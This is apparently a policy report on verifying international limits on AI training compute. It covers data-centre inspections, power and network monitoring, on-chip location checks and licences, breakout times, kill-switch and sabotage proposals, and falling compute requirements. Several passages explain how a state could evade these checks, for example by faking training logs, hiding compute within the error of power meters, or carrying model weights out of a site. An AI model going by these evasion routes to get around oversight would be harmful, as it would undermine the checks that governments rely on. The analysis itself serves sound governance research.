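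These checks are less reliable in practice. AI chips can produce slightly different results when they repeat the same job, so inspectors have to accept small differences, which a dishonest operator could exploit. An operator might also be able to fake the records of a training run that never happened. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats detecting such fakes as an open research problem.

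Sampling also can't reveal work that is missing from the log. An operator could record every permitted job truthfully and train a secret model in the time left over. To detect this, inspectors would need to know how much computing the declared jobs really took. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a job that needs 10²⁵ FLOP may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could falsely claim to have done this extra work and use the time for something else.

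Power readings could limit how much work an operator can hide, but only weakly on their own. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much secret computation even a perfect power meter could not rule out. The operator controls the data, the number format and the chip's settings, all of which affect how much energy an operation uses. In the worst case, measurements on Nvidia A100s could not rule out secret work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the secret work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

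The limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can also re-run the declared work and observe the chip's settings. Under the strictest conditions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, the operator could hide at most 5.9 per cent of capacity. If the same were true of H100s, a site with 100,000 of them could still do more than 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden work in two days, but would need about five years to repeat the GPT-6 Astra run.

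### Recording what enters and leaves

Inspectors could also monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would calculate a hash of all the data passing through these cables, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later, inspectors could ask for any part of the data, check it against its hash, and re-run the work to confirm that the data came from a declared job.

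The United States and China would each worry that the other had tampered with the device. The design therefore uses passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a cable so that each side can check the other's equipment. It also rewrites parts of the traffic where an operator could hide messages. Nobody had built the device when Cankaya and colleagues published the design in June 2026. They estimate that a demonstration version would take a small team of engineers a few months to build.

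The device would only make it harder to send a secret model out of the building. The operator could still train the model and use it on site. Guards would also have to search people at the doors, because a trillion-parameter model stored in 16-bit numbers takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

### Location checks, licences and usage limits

Mechanisms built into chips could do some of this work without inspectors. A server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers the server within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. Several servers can narrow down the chip's position, though not to a particular building.

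A location check shows that a chip has not moved far, but it doesn't show what the chip is doing. The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer at the declared site and use the real chip somewhere else.

Under a licensing scheme, a chip works at full speed only while it has a valid licence from a regulator. The regulator renews the licence if the operator has passed its inspections, so a smuggled or hidden chip soon becomes useless. The licence can last for a fixed period or a fixed amount of computing. For example, a licence for 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP would last one H100 about a week.

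A usage limit on each chip does not limit the size of a training run, because many chips can work together. With weekly licences of that size, 10,000 H100s could perform 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a week, six times the draft treaty's maximum. The regulator would also have to control which programs the chips could run or which other chips they could communicate with.

Chips could also produce signed records of their work. This requires secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could then certify which model, code and data the chip had used. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing that data to each other. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of it. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot project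 with Anthropic and the non-profit organisation OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

Most existing chips were not designed to enforce a treaty, but engineers might be able to add a separate security processor to them. In the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) proposal, this processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed box that destroys the chip if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version for location checks would take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Adding these processors would be especially important under a production moratorium, because no new, more secure chips would replace the old ones.

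### Why chips are hard to secure against their owners

An on-chip mechanism must keep working even if the chip's owner is a government that wants to break it. That government can take chips apart in its own laboratories for years, and a flaw it finds in one chip may affect every chip of the same model. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold.

Security features in other chips have a poor record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security component in 2020. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in security technologies made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Phones are a more hopeful example, since publicly known methods no longer break the protections on an up-to-date iPhone. But AI chip designers have less reason to invest in security, which can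 make chips slower and delay their release.

Rival governments would also distrust each other's manufacturers. The United States could not assume that a Huawei chip reported its work accurately, and China might fear that an American chip contained a hidden off switch. Each could ask to see the other's designs but would also need to confirm that the finished chips matched them. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single checking technique good enough against a highly capable adversary.

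On-chip mechanisms are safest from tampering at declared sites, where cameras and random inspections would make it harder to tamper with chips unnoticed. But inspectors already have other methods at those sites. On-chip mechanisms would add most at undeclared sites, where the owner is also freest to attack them.

### The problem of reinforcement learning

Most of these methods rely on a clear difference between training and inference, which reinforcement learning blurs. The model's attempts at a task are inference, and only updating its parameters afterwards looks like ordinary training. If the attempts are long, producing them can take most of the computation. From outside, the chips may appear to be serving customers, with short parameter updates in between.

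In the power experiments by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp, the hardest disguise to detect was a mixture of small LoRA updates and a lot of inference. This gives some reason for concern, because reinforcement learning can look much like that mixture even when nobody is trying to disguise it. The experiments concentrated on other kinds of training, so they don't show how reliably inspectors could recognise reinforcement learning.

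Slow links are also a weaker barrier to reinforcement learning. The groups of chips that attempt the tasks can send their attempts as text to a central group, without exchanging gradients. The central group updates the model and occasionally sends back a new copy. If it sent one every three hours, a 640-second transfer would take up only 6 per cent of the time. The attempts would come from a slightly outdated model, which might make learning less efficient. Lowering the limit to 250 megabits per second would strengthen the barrier, because each transfer would then take 18 hours.

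An agreement would have to define carefully which operations count as training. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning, and 90 per cent of that goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks. The run would use 5 × 10²³ FLOP, within the draft treaty's maximum, if only the updates to the model's weights counted, but five times the maximum if the attempts counted too.

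Even under a broad definition, an operator could collect answers from permitted inference and use them to train a model elsewhere. Inspectors at the first site would see only a normal service, so they would also need to know where the answers went.

Checking whether a model has changed may be more reliable. Operators could register a hash of each approved model, and inspectors could recompute a sample of its answers to confirm they came from the registered version. If the operator had trained the model further, the recomputed answers should differ from the originals. The effect of a very small update might be hard to distinguish from the normal variation between chips. The register would also have to include any added LoRA parameters.

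The distinction between training and inference could also become less useful because AI models can solve harder problems by using more computing during inference, without further training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of controls built into chips, warns that the distinction may therefore stop being a reliable basis for regulation. Scher and Thiergart also expect that future agreements may need to cover inference. Inspectors would then have to find out which model the chips were running and what it was doing.

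### How soon the methods could be ready

Two major assessments from July 2025 concluded that governments could not yet reliably verify how data centres used their chips, but could develop the means to do so. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that rules on data-centre computing would become verifiable after five years of serious effort, which means mid-2030 at the earliest. One version of their plan requires special verification hardware in data centres and a shared data centre where both sides could run confidential checks.

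Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would quickly reduce the computing needed. They also assumed that inspectors might have to check secret military and intelligence work. Verification could be possible sooner if conditions are easier than they assumed.

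*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent sources of evidence: on-chip features, network monitors, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. It concludes that governments could eventually use all six, but that states could probably evade the technical ones until much more research is done. Accurate measurements might require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology, but they depend on whether staff will keep a secret.

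Scher and Thiergart estimated the feasibility and development time of individual methods in a report dated November 2024, which they re-released in June 2025. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded similar methods by how ready the technology was. High meant there were no technological obstacles, Medium meant the method still needed significant work, and Low meant there were no working prototypes and important details were undecided.

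| Method | Scher and Thiergart: feasibility and development time | Barnett and colleagues: readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of data centres | High, under 1 year | High |
| Limits on links between groups | High, under 1 year | High |
| Electrical signatures of permitted work | High, under 2 years | High |
| Re-running samples of work | Medium, 1–5 years | Not graded separately |
| Chips that can only do inference | Medium, 1–4 years | Medium |
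| Location checks by chips | High, 2–4 years | Low |
| FlexHEG | Medium, 2–5 years | Low |

The grades for location checks differ because Scher and Thiergart asked whether engineers could develop the method, while Barnett and colleagues asked whether it already existed. Barnett and colleagues also graded software-based monitoring Low, and operators may find it easier to defeat. Inference-only chips would make many checks unnecessary, but they would have to be very bad at training. Scher and Thiergart note that someone has already adapted Amazon's Inferentia, a chip designed for inference, to train a model.

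The High grade for electrical signatures looks generous. Barnett and colleagues gave a single grade to all monitoring at the level of the data centre, including much simpler methods such as limiting the links between chips. Two years after Scher and Thiergart made their estimates, Kimpson had shown that signatures could work on one chip with one small model. No study described here has tested them at a working data centre whose operator was trying to cheat. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to regulate inference, still rates power monitoring of inference as speculative. It gives a better rating, "near-term", to using a chip's security features to prove how inference ran.

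### Switching off chips that inspectors can't verify

Governments could start monitoring before all these methods were ready, because the draft treaty requires operators to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot verify. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could be ready to confirm such shutdowns within a year.

This rule gives operators a strong reason to cooperate, because they lose the use of their chips until inspectors are satisfied. Without it, an operator could gain time for secret training by delaying inspectors or keeping a confusing log. Governments could even begin an agreement with most large clusters switched off and restart them one at a time as inspectors became able to check them.

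The number of chips that could safely run unchecked depends on the training limit. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, almost every chip at a site would need checking, because 32 H100s could reach that limit in a year. The loosest proposed limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, would take about 32,000 H100s a year to reach, so inspectors could tolerate far more uncertainty.

Switching off chips would disrupt any hospitals, banks or power companies that had come to depend on them. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI chips away from other important computers, so that inspectors can cut power to the chips without shutting down the other computers. The two governments would also need a fair way to settle disputes, since either could claim to be unsatisfied just to keep its rival's chips off.

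Military AI would be the hardest case. A government that used AI to analyse intelligence or defend its airspace would be reluctant to show inspectors what the chips were doing, and just as reluctant to switch them off. If it won an exemption, its rivals would demand one too, and each exempt site could hide a prohibited training run.

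## How much warning each route gives

A government that has decided to break an agreement won't necessarily hide it. It might expel the inspectors and start training, betting that it can finish before anyone stops it. Breakout time is the time it needs to finish a prohibited training run after making that decision. The other governments can stop it only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

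Scher and colleagues define breakout slightly differently, as the time between starting to build a superintelligence and succeeding. Governments would most like to know this figure, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how much training a superintelligence needs. It is much easier to calculate how long a training run of a given size would take.

### Four starting points

A state that wants to train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents can begin at once if the chips are already running at a declared site. At the same precision and utilisation as before, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days and 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra needed, in about four months. A site with 700,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 40 hours.

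If the chips are in sealed storage, the state has to reinstall them first. The fastest known installation gives a rough lower limit on how long this takes. In 2024 xAI fitted out a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days, and it began training 19 days after the first rack arrived. A state that had kept its building, power supply and cooling might therefore reach 10²⁶ FLOP about a month after breaking the seals. If it also had to prepare a building, it would need four or five months.

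If governments have destroyed the chips but left the factories, the state must make new chips. Turning a blank wafer into a finished advanced chip takes up to six months, during which the state could prepare its data centre. A state that controlled the leading factories would have little trouble making enough chips. Epoch AI's sales figures imply that the world produced roughly 12 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so 100,000 of them is about three days' output. China would take longer because it is short of high-bandwidth memory.

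Once the chip factories are gone as well, the state has to rebuild an industry, which is why Scher and colleagues estimate that it would take a decade or more.

| Starting point | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored chips in use | 12 days | 4 months | Calculation |
| Chips in sealed storage | 1 to 4½ months | 4½ to 8 months | xAI's installation times |
| Chips destroyed, factories intact | About 7 months | 10 to 11 months | Normal production times |
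| Factories dismantled too | Perhaps a decade or more | Perhaps a decade or more | Judgement of Scher and colleagues |

The middle two rows are rough estimates that assume the state has the staff, software and data ready, and that its factories have kept making other chips. A factory that had stood idle for years would take longer to restart.

### The case for removing chips and factories

The strongest argument for prohibition is that existing chips may make breakout too fast, an objection Scher and colleagues raise to their own monitoring plan. To break out, a state without chips or factories would have to go through a process they call "lengthy and conspicuous", so its rivals would have more time to respond and would probably notice sooner. The essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* argues for this route and proposes removing both the advanced chips and the factories that make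 them.

Most of the extra time comes from removing the factories. Destroying every chip but leaving the factories lengthens the 10²⁶ FLOP breakout time from 12 days to about seven months, which is useful but far short of a decade.

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion by modelling military strikes on AI hardware. In the model, destroying 50 to 90 per cent of a country's existing chips barely changed when it reached superintelligence, because the factories soon replaced them. Attacking the factories instead caused a maximum delay almost ten times as long.

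But the delays from strikes in the model are much shorter than a decade. They last roughly one to five years, and no more than three if the strikes come in the last year before superintelligence. This is partly because the model describes a war, in which some chips survive, many suppliers escape damage and researchers keep improving their methods. A treaty could dismantle the industry more thoroughly and also restrict research.

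Scher and colleagues' estimate of a decade is also a judgement, and it is conditional on AI methods not improving. ASML took about two decades to develop EUV lithography, but a state rebuilding the industry would have experienced engineers and existing designs to work from. It might not need EUV, since SMIC has made AI chips with older machines. Unless governments also dismantled the older factories, which supply chips for cars and many other products, a determined state could probably produce some AI chips in well under ten years.

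### Whether other governments could act in time

Scher and colleagues reply that verification and enforcement would be enough, and that the longer breakout time does not clearly justify shutting off all AI chips. Their argument depends on governments detecting a violation, agreeing on a response and carrying it out within weeks or a few months.

Detection would be quick if a state openly expelled inspectors, but harder if it trained secretly at a declared site while appearing to cooperate. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three methods, and its author would need to see at least one of them before trusting checks on inference to slow training substantially. One method proves what more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation was used for, and another wipes the chips' memory every few minutes. The author knows of no prototype that meets any of these standards.

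Past crises suggest that deciding how to respond could take longer than detection. President Kennedy learned of Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade six days later. Six days is half of a 12-day breakout, and this was an unusually fast decision by a single government. In 2007 Israel bombed a secret Syrian reactor about six months after obtaining photographs of it. The United Nations Security Council first imposed sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme in October 2006, almost four years after the country broke the seals at Yongbyon.

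The available responses also differ greatly in speed. For states outside an agreement, MIRI describes measures that escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, then to seizing or disabling hardware. Sanctions usually take months or years to have much effect, so they could deter a breakout but probably not stop one already under way. If the breakout used chips that were already running, governments would have to turn to the most dangerous measures almost immediately.

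MIRI acknowledges that other states with their own chips may abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubt they can stop a violator's project. Under prohibition they could not do this, because nobody would have chips to race with.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled how the time available to respond to cheating changes during a pause in AI development. In the model, two countries pause, and the one that is six months behind secretly resumes. If it resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, catching up takes 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause. A system that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year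 later.

Growth in computing power drives this decline. If a production moratorium stopped that growth, the catch-up time in Gan's model would stay at around 12 months. From the start, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up.

Gan also considers how much monitoring countries would accept. In his main example, a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, because the cheater risks losing the benefits of the agreement. But a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 5 per cent would take about 4.5 times as much monitoring as the two countries would accept. The inputs are illustrative, but the example shows that an agreement can deter a rational government and still have a poor chance of stopping a reckless one.

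### Gaining time while keeping the chips

Governments could try to respond faster instead of making a breakout take longer. Scher and colleagues want chips kept in a few sites partly for this reason. Such sites are easier to watch and disable, and a state that expects to lose its chips has less reason to attempt a breakout. However, a very large site can finish a training run faster. Inspectors could reduce that problem by dividing each site's chips into groups with slow links between them, though the operator could reconnect the groups after expelling the inspectors.

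The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also allows for remote switches that its Executive Council could use to disable chips when inspectors cannot verify compliance. But either the United States or China could veto a decision to disable its own chips. Giving each country direct control of switches in the other's data centres would avoid this problem.

Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, relies on such switches. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. American chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. The chips would stop when the messages did, so a state could not keep its data centre running by cutting the connection.

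A multi-party licence applies the same idea to individual jobs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which the chips for a training run would start only after every party had approved the work. Because this moves the check to before the run, a state would first have to defeat the security on its chips to train without approval.

If the switches worked, a state that broke the rules would be in much the same position as one whose chips had been destroyed. But the switches would have to survive attack by the government that has the chips. They would also give each country power over the other's economy. In a trade dispute, either could threaten to turn off the chips that run its rival's hospitals and banks, so governments might be reluctant to let such services depend on AI.

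Plan A therefore adds a physical threat, called mutually assured compute destruction. New American data centres would be built in Mongolia, next to China, and new Chinese ones in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could easily defend its chips there. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's authors, predicts that if the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips to keep the other from capturing them. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, presents this as a bloodless alternative to a third world war.

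If the deal failed, both sides would fall back on smaller stocks of chips in "cold storage", in proportions that reflect the balance of power before the deal. These reserves make the agreement more acceptable, but they also limit how much warning it gives. A state could begin installing its reserve immediately, and the fastest installation of 100,000 chips took less than three weeks.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, raises further doubts. A country planning to cheat might secretly disable its switches, send troops to defend its data centres, or copy its new models elsewhere before anyone destroyed the chips. The arrangement also becomes harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, China might be able to reach some European data centres that the United States could not, so the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

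Forethought worries most that governments would not carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side refrains from attacking to avoid retaliation. Here, the same fear would discourage a government from enforcing the deal, since if it destroyed its rival's chips, it would lose its own. China would have a particular reason to hesitate, because it would be much further behind the United States if both lost their active chips. In Plan A's figures for 2040, China has a little over half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much in cold storage.

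Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could make the decision and bomb data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy both countries' data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related criticism that Plan A explains in detail how each side could destroy the other's chips but contains no decision procedures.

Plan A would also allow the stock of chips to grow. Forethought calculates that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold between the start of the pause and 2033, and 10,000-fold by 2040. Using an AI Futures Project estimate, it concludes that if the agreement collapsed, rapid AI-driven progress would be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. Progress that would otherwise take a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. No government could be confident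 of responding in that time, which is a strong reason to limit chip production even in an agreement that relies on monitoring.

### Threatening sabotage without a treaty

Governments could also threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project without any agreement to limit chips. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed this form of deterrence in 2025 and called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If the threat was believable, a state would gain nothing by trying to build superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to disrupt the project, first through covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by attacking its data centres.

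The threat works only if rivals know where the data centres are and can recognise a dangerous project early enough to disrupt it, and if the target believes they can. The proposal therefore calls for transparency about data centres and clear warnings about which actions would follow which violations. It also recommends building data centres far from cities.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open how the right countries could gain the ability to sabotage one another's projects, and what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like. A monitoring agreement would provide some of the information needed for sabotage, because its register of declared sites is also a list of targets. Without an agreement, the threat of attack gives states a reason to bury their data centres or spread them out, which makes them harder to detect.

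*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a missile attack on a nuclear power's data centre could lead to nuclear war. It also predicts that the threat of such an attack will weaken once developers no longer need large data centres. In the strike model described earlier, an effective attack would involve several dozen targets, including factories. China would have to hit more targets than the United States would, and its armed forces are less able to operate far from home.

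An attack might even speed up a rival's project. In the model, a government that gave 90 per cent of its surviving and future computing power to its leading company almost cancelled out the delay from combined strikes on data centres and factories. Attacks worked best early, when there would be least evidence to justify them. On this evidence, sabotage might delay superintelligence by a few years in an emergency, but it would be a poor way to prevent it indefinitely.

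### The Iran nuclear deal

Inspections and limits on equipment can reinforce each other, as they did in the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. Before the deal, American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. The deal aimed to extend that to at least a year.

To achieve this, Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It put the rest in storage under international monitoring, shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. Inspectors watched its declared sites continuously and could demand access to suspicious ones, and disputes over access had to be settled within 24 days. A training run on AI chips already in use could reach 10²⁶ FLOP twice over in those 24 days.

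Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, in 2021. It removed 27 of the inspectors' cameras in 2022. In February 2023 a Pentagon official told Congress that Iran could make enough material for a bomb in about 12 days.

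Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. United Nations sanctions returned that September, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

The limits on equipment kept some of their value after the deal began to fail, because Iran needed time to rebuild its stock and reinstall centrifuges. Inspections were easier to undo, since Iran could remove a camera in minutes. The bombing came more than two years after the 12-day estimate. A short breakout time didn't mean Iran had decided to build a bomb, and governments disagreed about its intentions throughout. They would probably also disagree about what a rival intended to do with a data centre, but they might have only days or weeks to settle the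 question.

*AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, proposes applying the Iran deal's design to AI. It attributes the deal's collapse mainly to politics and predicts that China would be an easier partner than Iran. That may be too optimistic, because an AI agreement would also face political changes in both the United States and China, and neither could coerce the other as easily as the United States could pressure Iran.

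The essay recommends a breakout time of at least two to three years for AI. Estimates for AI are less certain than for uranium, so the essay prefers a target long enough to allow for error: a three-year target might yield only one year, and a one-year target only four months. Unlike enriched uranium, AI also speeds up its own development. The essay therefore suggests deleting the most capable existing models, including GPT-6, as well as limiting chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers a similar rollback but warns that it would be difficult to verify, because inspectors would have to confirm that nobody had kept a copy.

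None of the first three starting points in the table meets the two-year target for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. A state could meet the target if it kept no more than about 16,000 H100-equivalents, less than a thousandth of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

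## What happens as dangerous AI needs fewer chips

Both approaches assume that training a dangerous AI takes a large number of chips. That number falls every year because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. A limit that is strict enough today may be too loose in a few years, even if nobody breaks it.

### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers call this trend algorithmic progress, although better training data also contributes to it. If a new method needs 10²³ FLOP to match a model that took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the gain is threefold. To measure the trend, researchers often choose a level of test performance and track how quickly the computation models need to reach it falls. Others fit a statistical model to data on many AI models.

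The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Scher and colleagues use this figure, which amounts to an almost threefold reduction each year. However, it covers only past progress in pre-training.

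Estimates from newer models are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and others, gives about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16-fold or 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method. A reader on LessWrong objected that two unusually inefficient models had driven the result, but excluding them lowered the higher figure only to about 44-fold. Ho's own best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), was tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure was between twofold and 50-fold.

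Controlled experiments suggest slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and datasets of successive years. Efficiency rose only 1.57-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Over the whole period, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain and better model designs for a 3.7-fold gain.

One reason for the gap is that some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with its predecessor. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient in a tiny run, and they extrapolated that it would be more than 300 times as efficient at 10²² FLOP. They estimate that overall efficiency rose 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023.

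A secret run large enough to worry about would benefit much more from new methods than the runs in which Gundlach and colleagues found little progress. Those runs used around 10¹⁶ FLOP, a millionth of the level at which the draft treaty begins supervision, so the finding gives inspectors little reassurance about cheats with few chips.

Under an agreement, preventing unprecedented AI may be easier than stopping developers from copying what already exists. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to larger training runs, and only a 7.5-fold gain to methods that developers share. Over the same period, the computation needed for more modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000.

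### From 100,000 chips to 400

Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the same job in the same time needs:

100,000 ÷ *g*ᵗ chips

| Yearly gain | Basis | 10,000 chips suffice after | 16 chips suffice after | Chips needed after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han's small models | 5.1 years | 19 years | 10,500 |
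| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.1 years | 12 years | 2,400 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 8 years | 400 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess, 2026 | 1 year | 3.8 years | 1 |

As an example, training a dangerous AI might initially take 100,000 chips. If that number fell at the historical rate, it would reach 10,000 within about two years, roughly the size of the smallest undisguised site that satellites can reliably find. After five years, it would be lower than the number of chips the Shenzhen repair company can fix in a month.

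A fixed limit on total FLOP loses its value in the same way. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, 10²⁴ FLOP will be enough to match GPT-6 Astra in a little over six years, or in three years if it falls tenfold a year.

Governments could keep lowering the limits. Scher and colleagues point out that the largest cluster left unmonitored would have to shrink as fast as the computing power needed to train dangerous AI. If the limit started at 16 H100-equivalents and fell to a third of its size each year, it would be about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and a single RTX 4090 gaming card after three and a half.

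### Which parts of each route weaken

The search for undeclared chips would be the first part of monitoring to fail. At declared sites, Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more as more people become able to break the rules. Some methods would also need adjusting, such as keeping the links between groups of 128 chips slow. If the number of chips needed keeps falling at the historical rate, in six years one such group could do what takes 100,000 chips today, and slow links would no longer prevent dangerous training.

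A ban on data-centre chips would hold up better than monitoring at first, because a violator would still have to obtain chips. But each chip that escaped destruction would become more valuable, and the advance warning would shrink. Today, a state limited to 16,000 H100-equivalents would need about two years for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. To keep the same warning after five years of threefold yearly efficiency gains, the cap would have to fall to 66 H100-equivalents.

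Banning AI chips and monitoring data centres both stop working once ordinary computers can train dangerous AI. Four hundred H100s are about as fast as 1,200 RTX 4090s, gaming cards that a small company could buy. If a dangerous training run needed only a few of these cards, governments would have to control consumer electronics. To avoid that, they would have to stop training methods from improving that far.

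### Training across many sites

Distributed training spreads one run over many small or distant clusters. It needs at least as much computation as ordinary training, but no single site has to be large.

The main difficulty is sending updates between sites. DiLoCo, a method Google researchers published in 2023, reduces the traffic by letting each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. If a step takes five seconds and the sites exchange updates every 500 steps, the 640-second transfer from the earlier bandwidth example makes the run about a quarter longer. Exchanging updates after every step would make it 129 times as long.

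Developers have already trained some fairly large models on such networks. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, using clusters on three continents, and kept the chips busy 83 per cent of the time. In 2026 Joel Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. Independent participants trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and their chips spent roughly 94 per cent of the time computing.

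A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10²² FLOP and Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, almost half the draft treaty's limit for any training. GPT-6 Astra took about 2,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Distributed training is therefore already a problem for a strict limit, though a more distant problem for a loose one.

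Repeating the GPT-6 Astra run in a year would take about 1,900 clusters of 16 H100s, or 2,300 if they lost 17 per cent of their time to network delays. Memory would be another obstacle, because each site normally holds a complete copy of the model. Just storing a trillion-parameter model takes more memory than the draft treaty allows an unregistered cluster, and training it takes considerably more.

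*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that a memory limit of this kind might be enough to prevent dangerous distributed training. If not, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, rely on intelligence agencies, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled operator might disguise it. A ban on all AI chips would do more, because it would remove the legal sets of 16 chips that someone could link together for distributed training.

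### Models that already exist

Limits on training come too late once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few chips can run the finished model. He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, help build another model that could, or do either after modification.

Even if a government deleted every copy of the model, it could not prove this to a rival. Developers keep many copies during training, on different chips and in saved checkpoints, and copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem.

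Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are even harder to contain. The leading ones take up about 1 terabyte, so they fit in the memory of a cluster that the draft treaty would leave unregistered. Users can also train them further on the same hardware.

Developers can also use existing models to train new ones with less compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the earlier model BERT while using 3 per cent of the training compute. Each powerful model that becomes freely available could therefore reduce the number of chips the next developer needs.

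### How much AI research AI now does

AI research is the most important case for these agreements, because a model that can do AI research may weaken the limits on training. The best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

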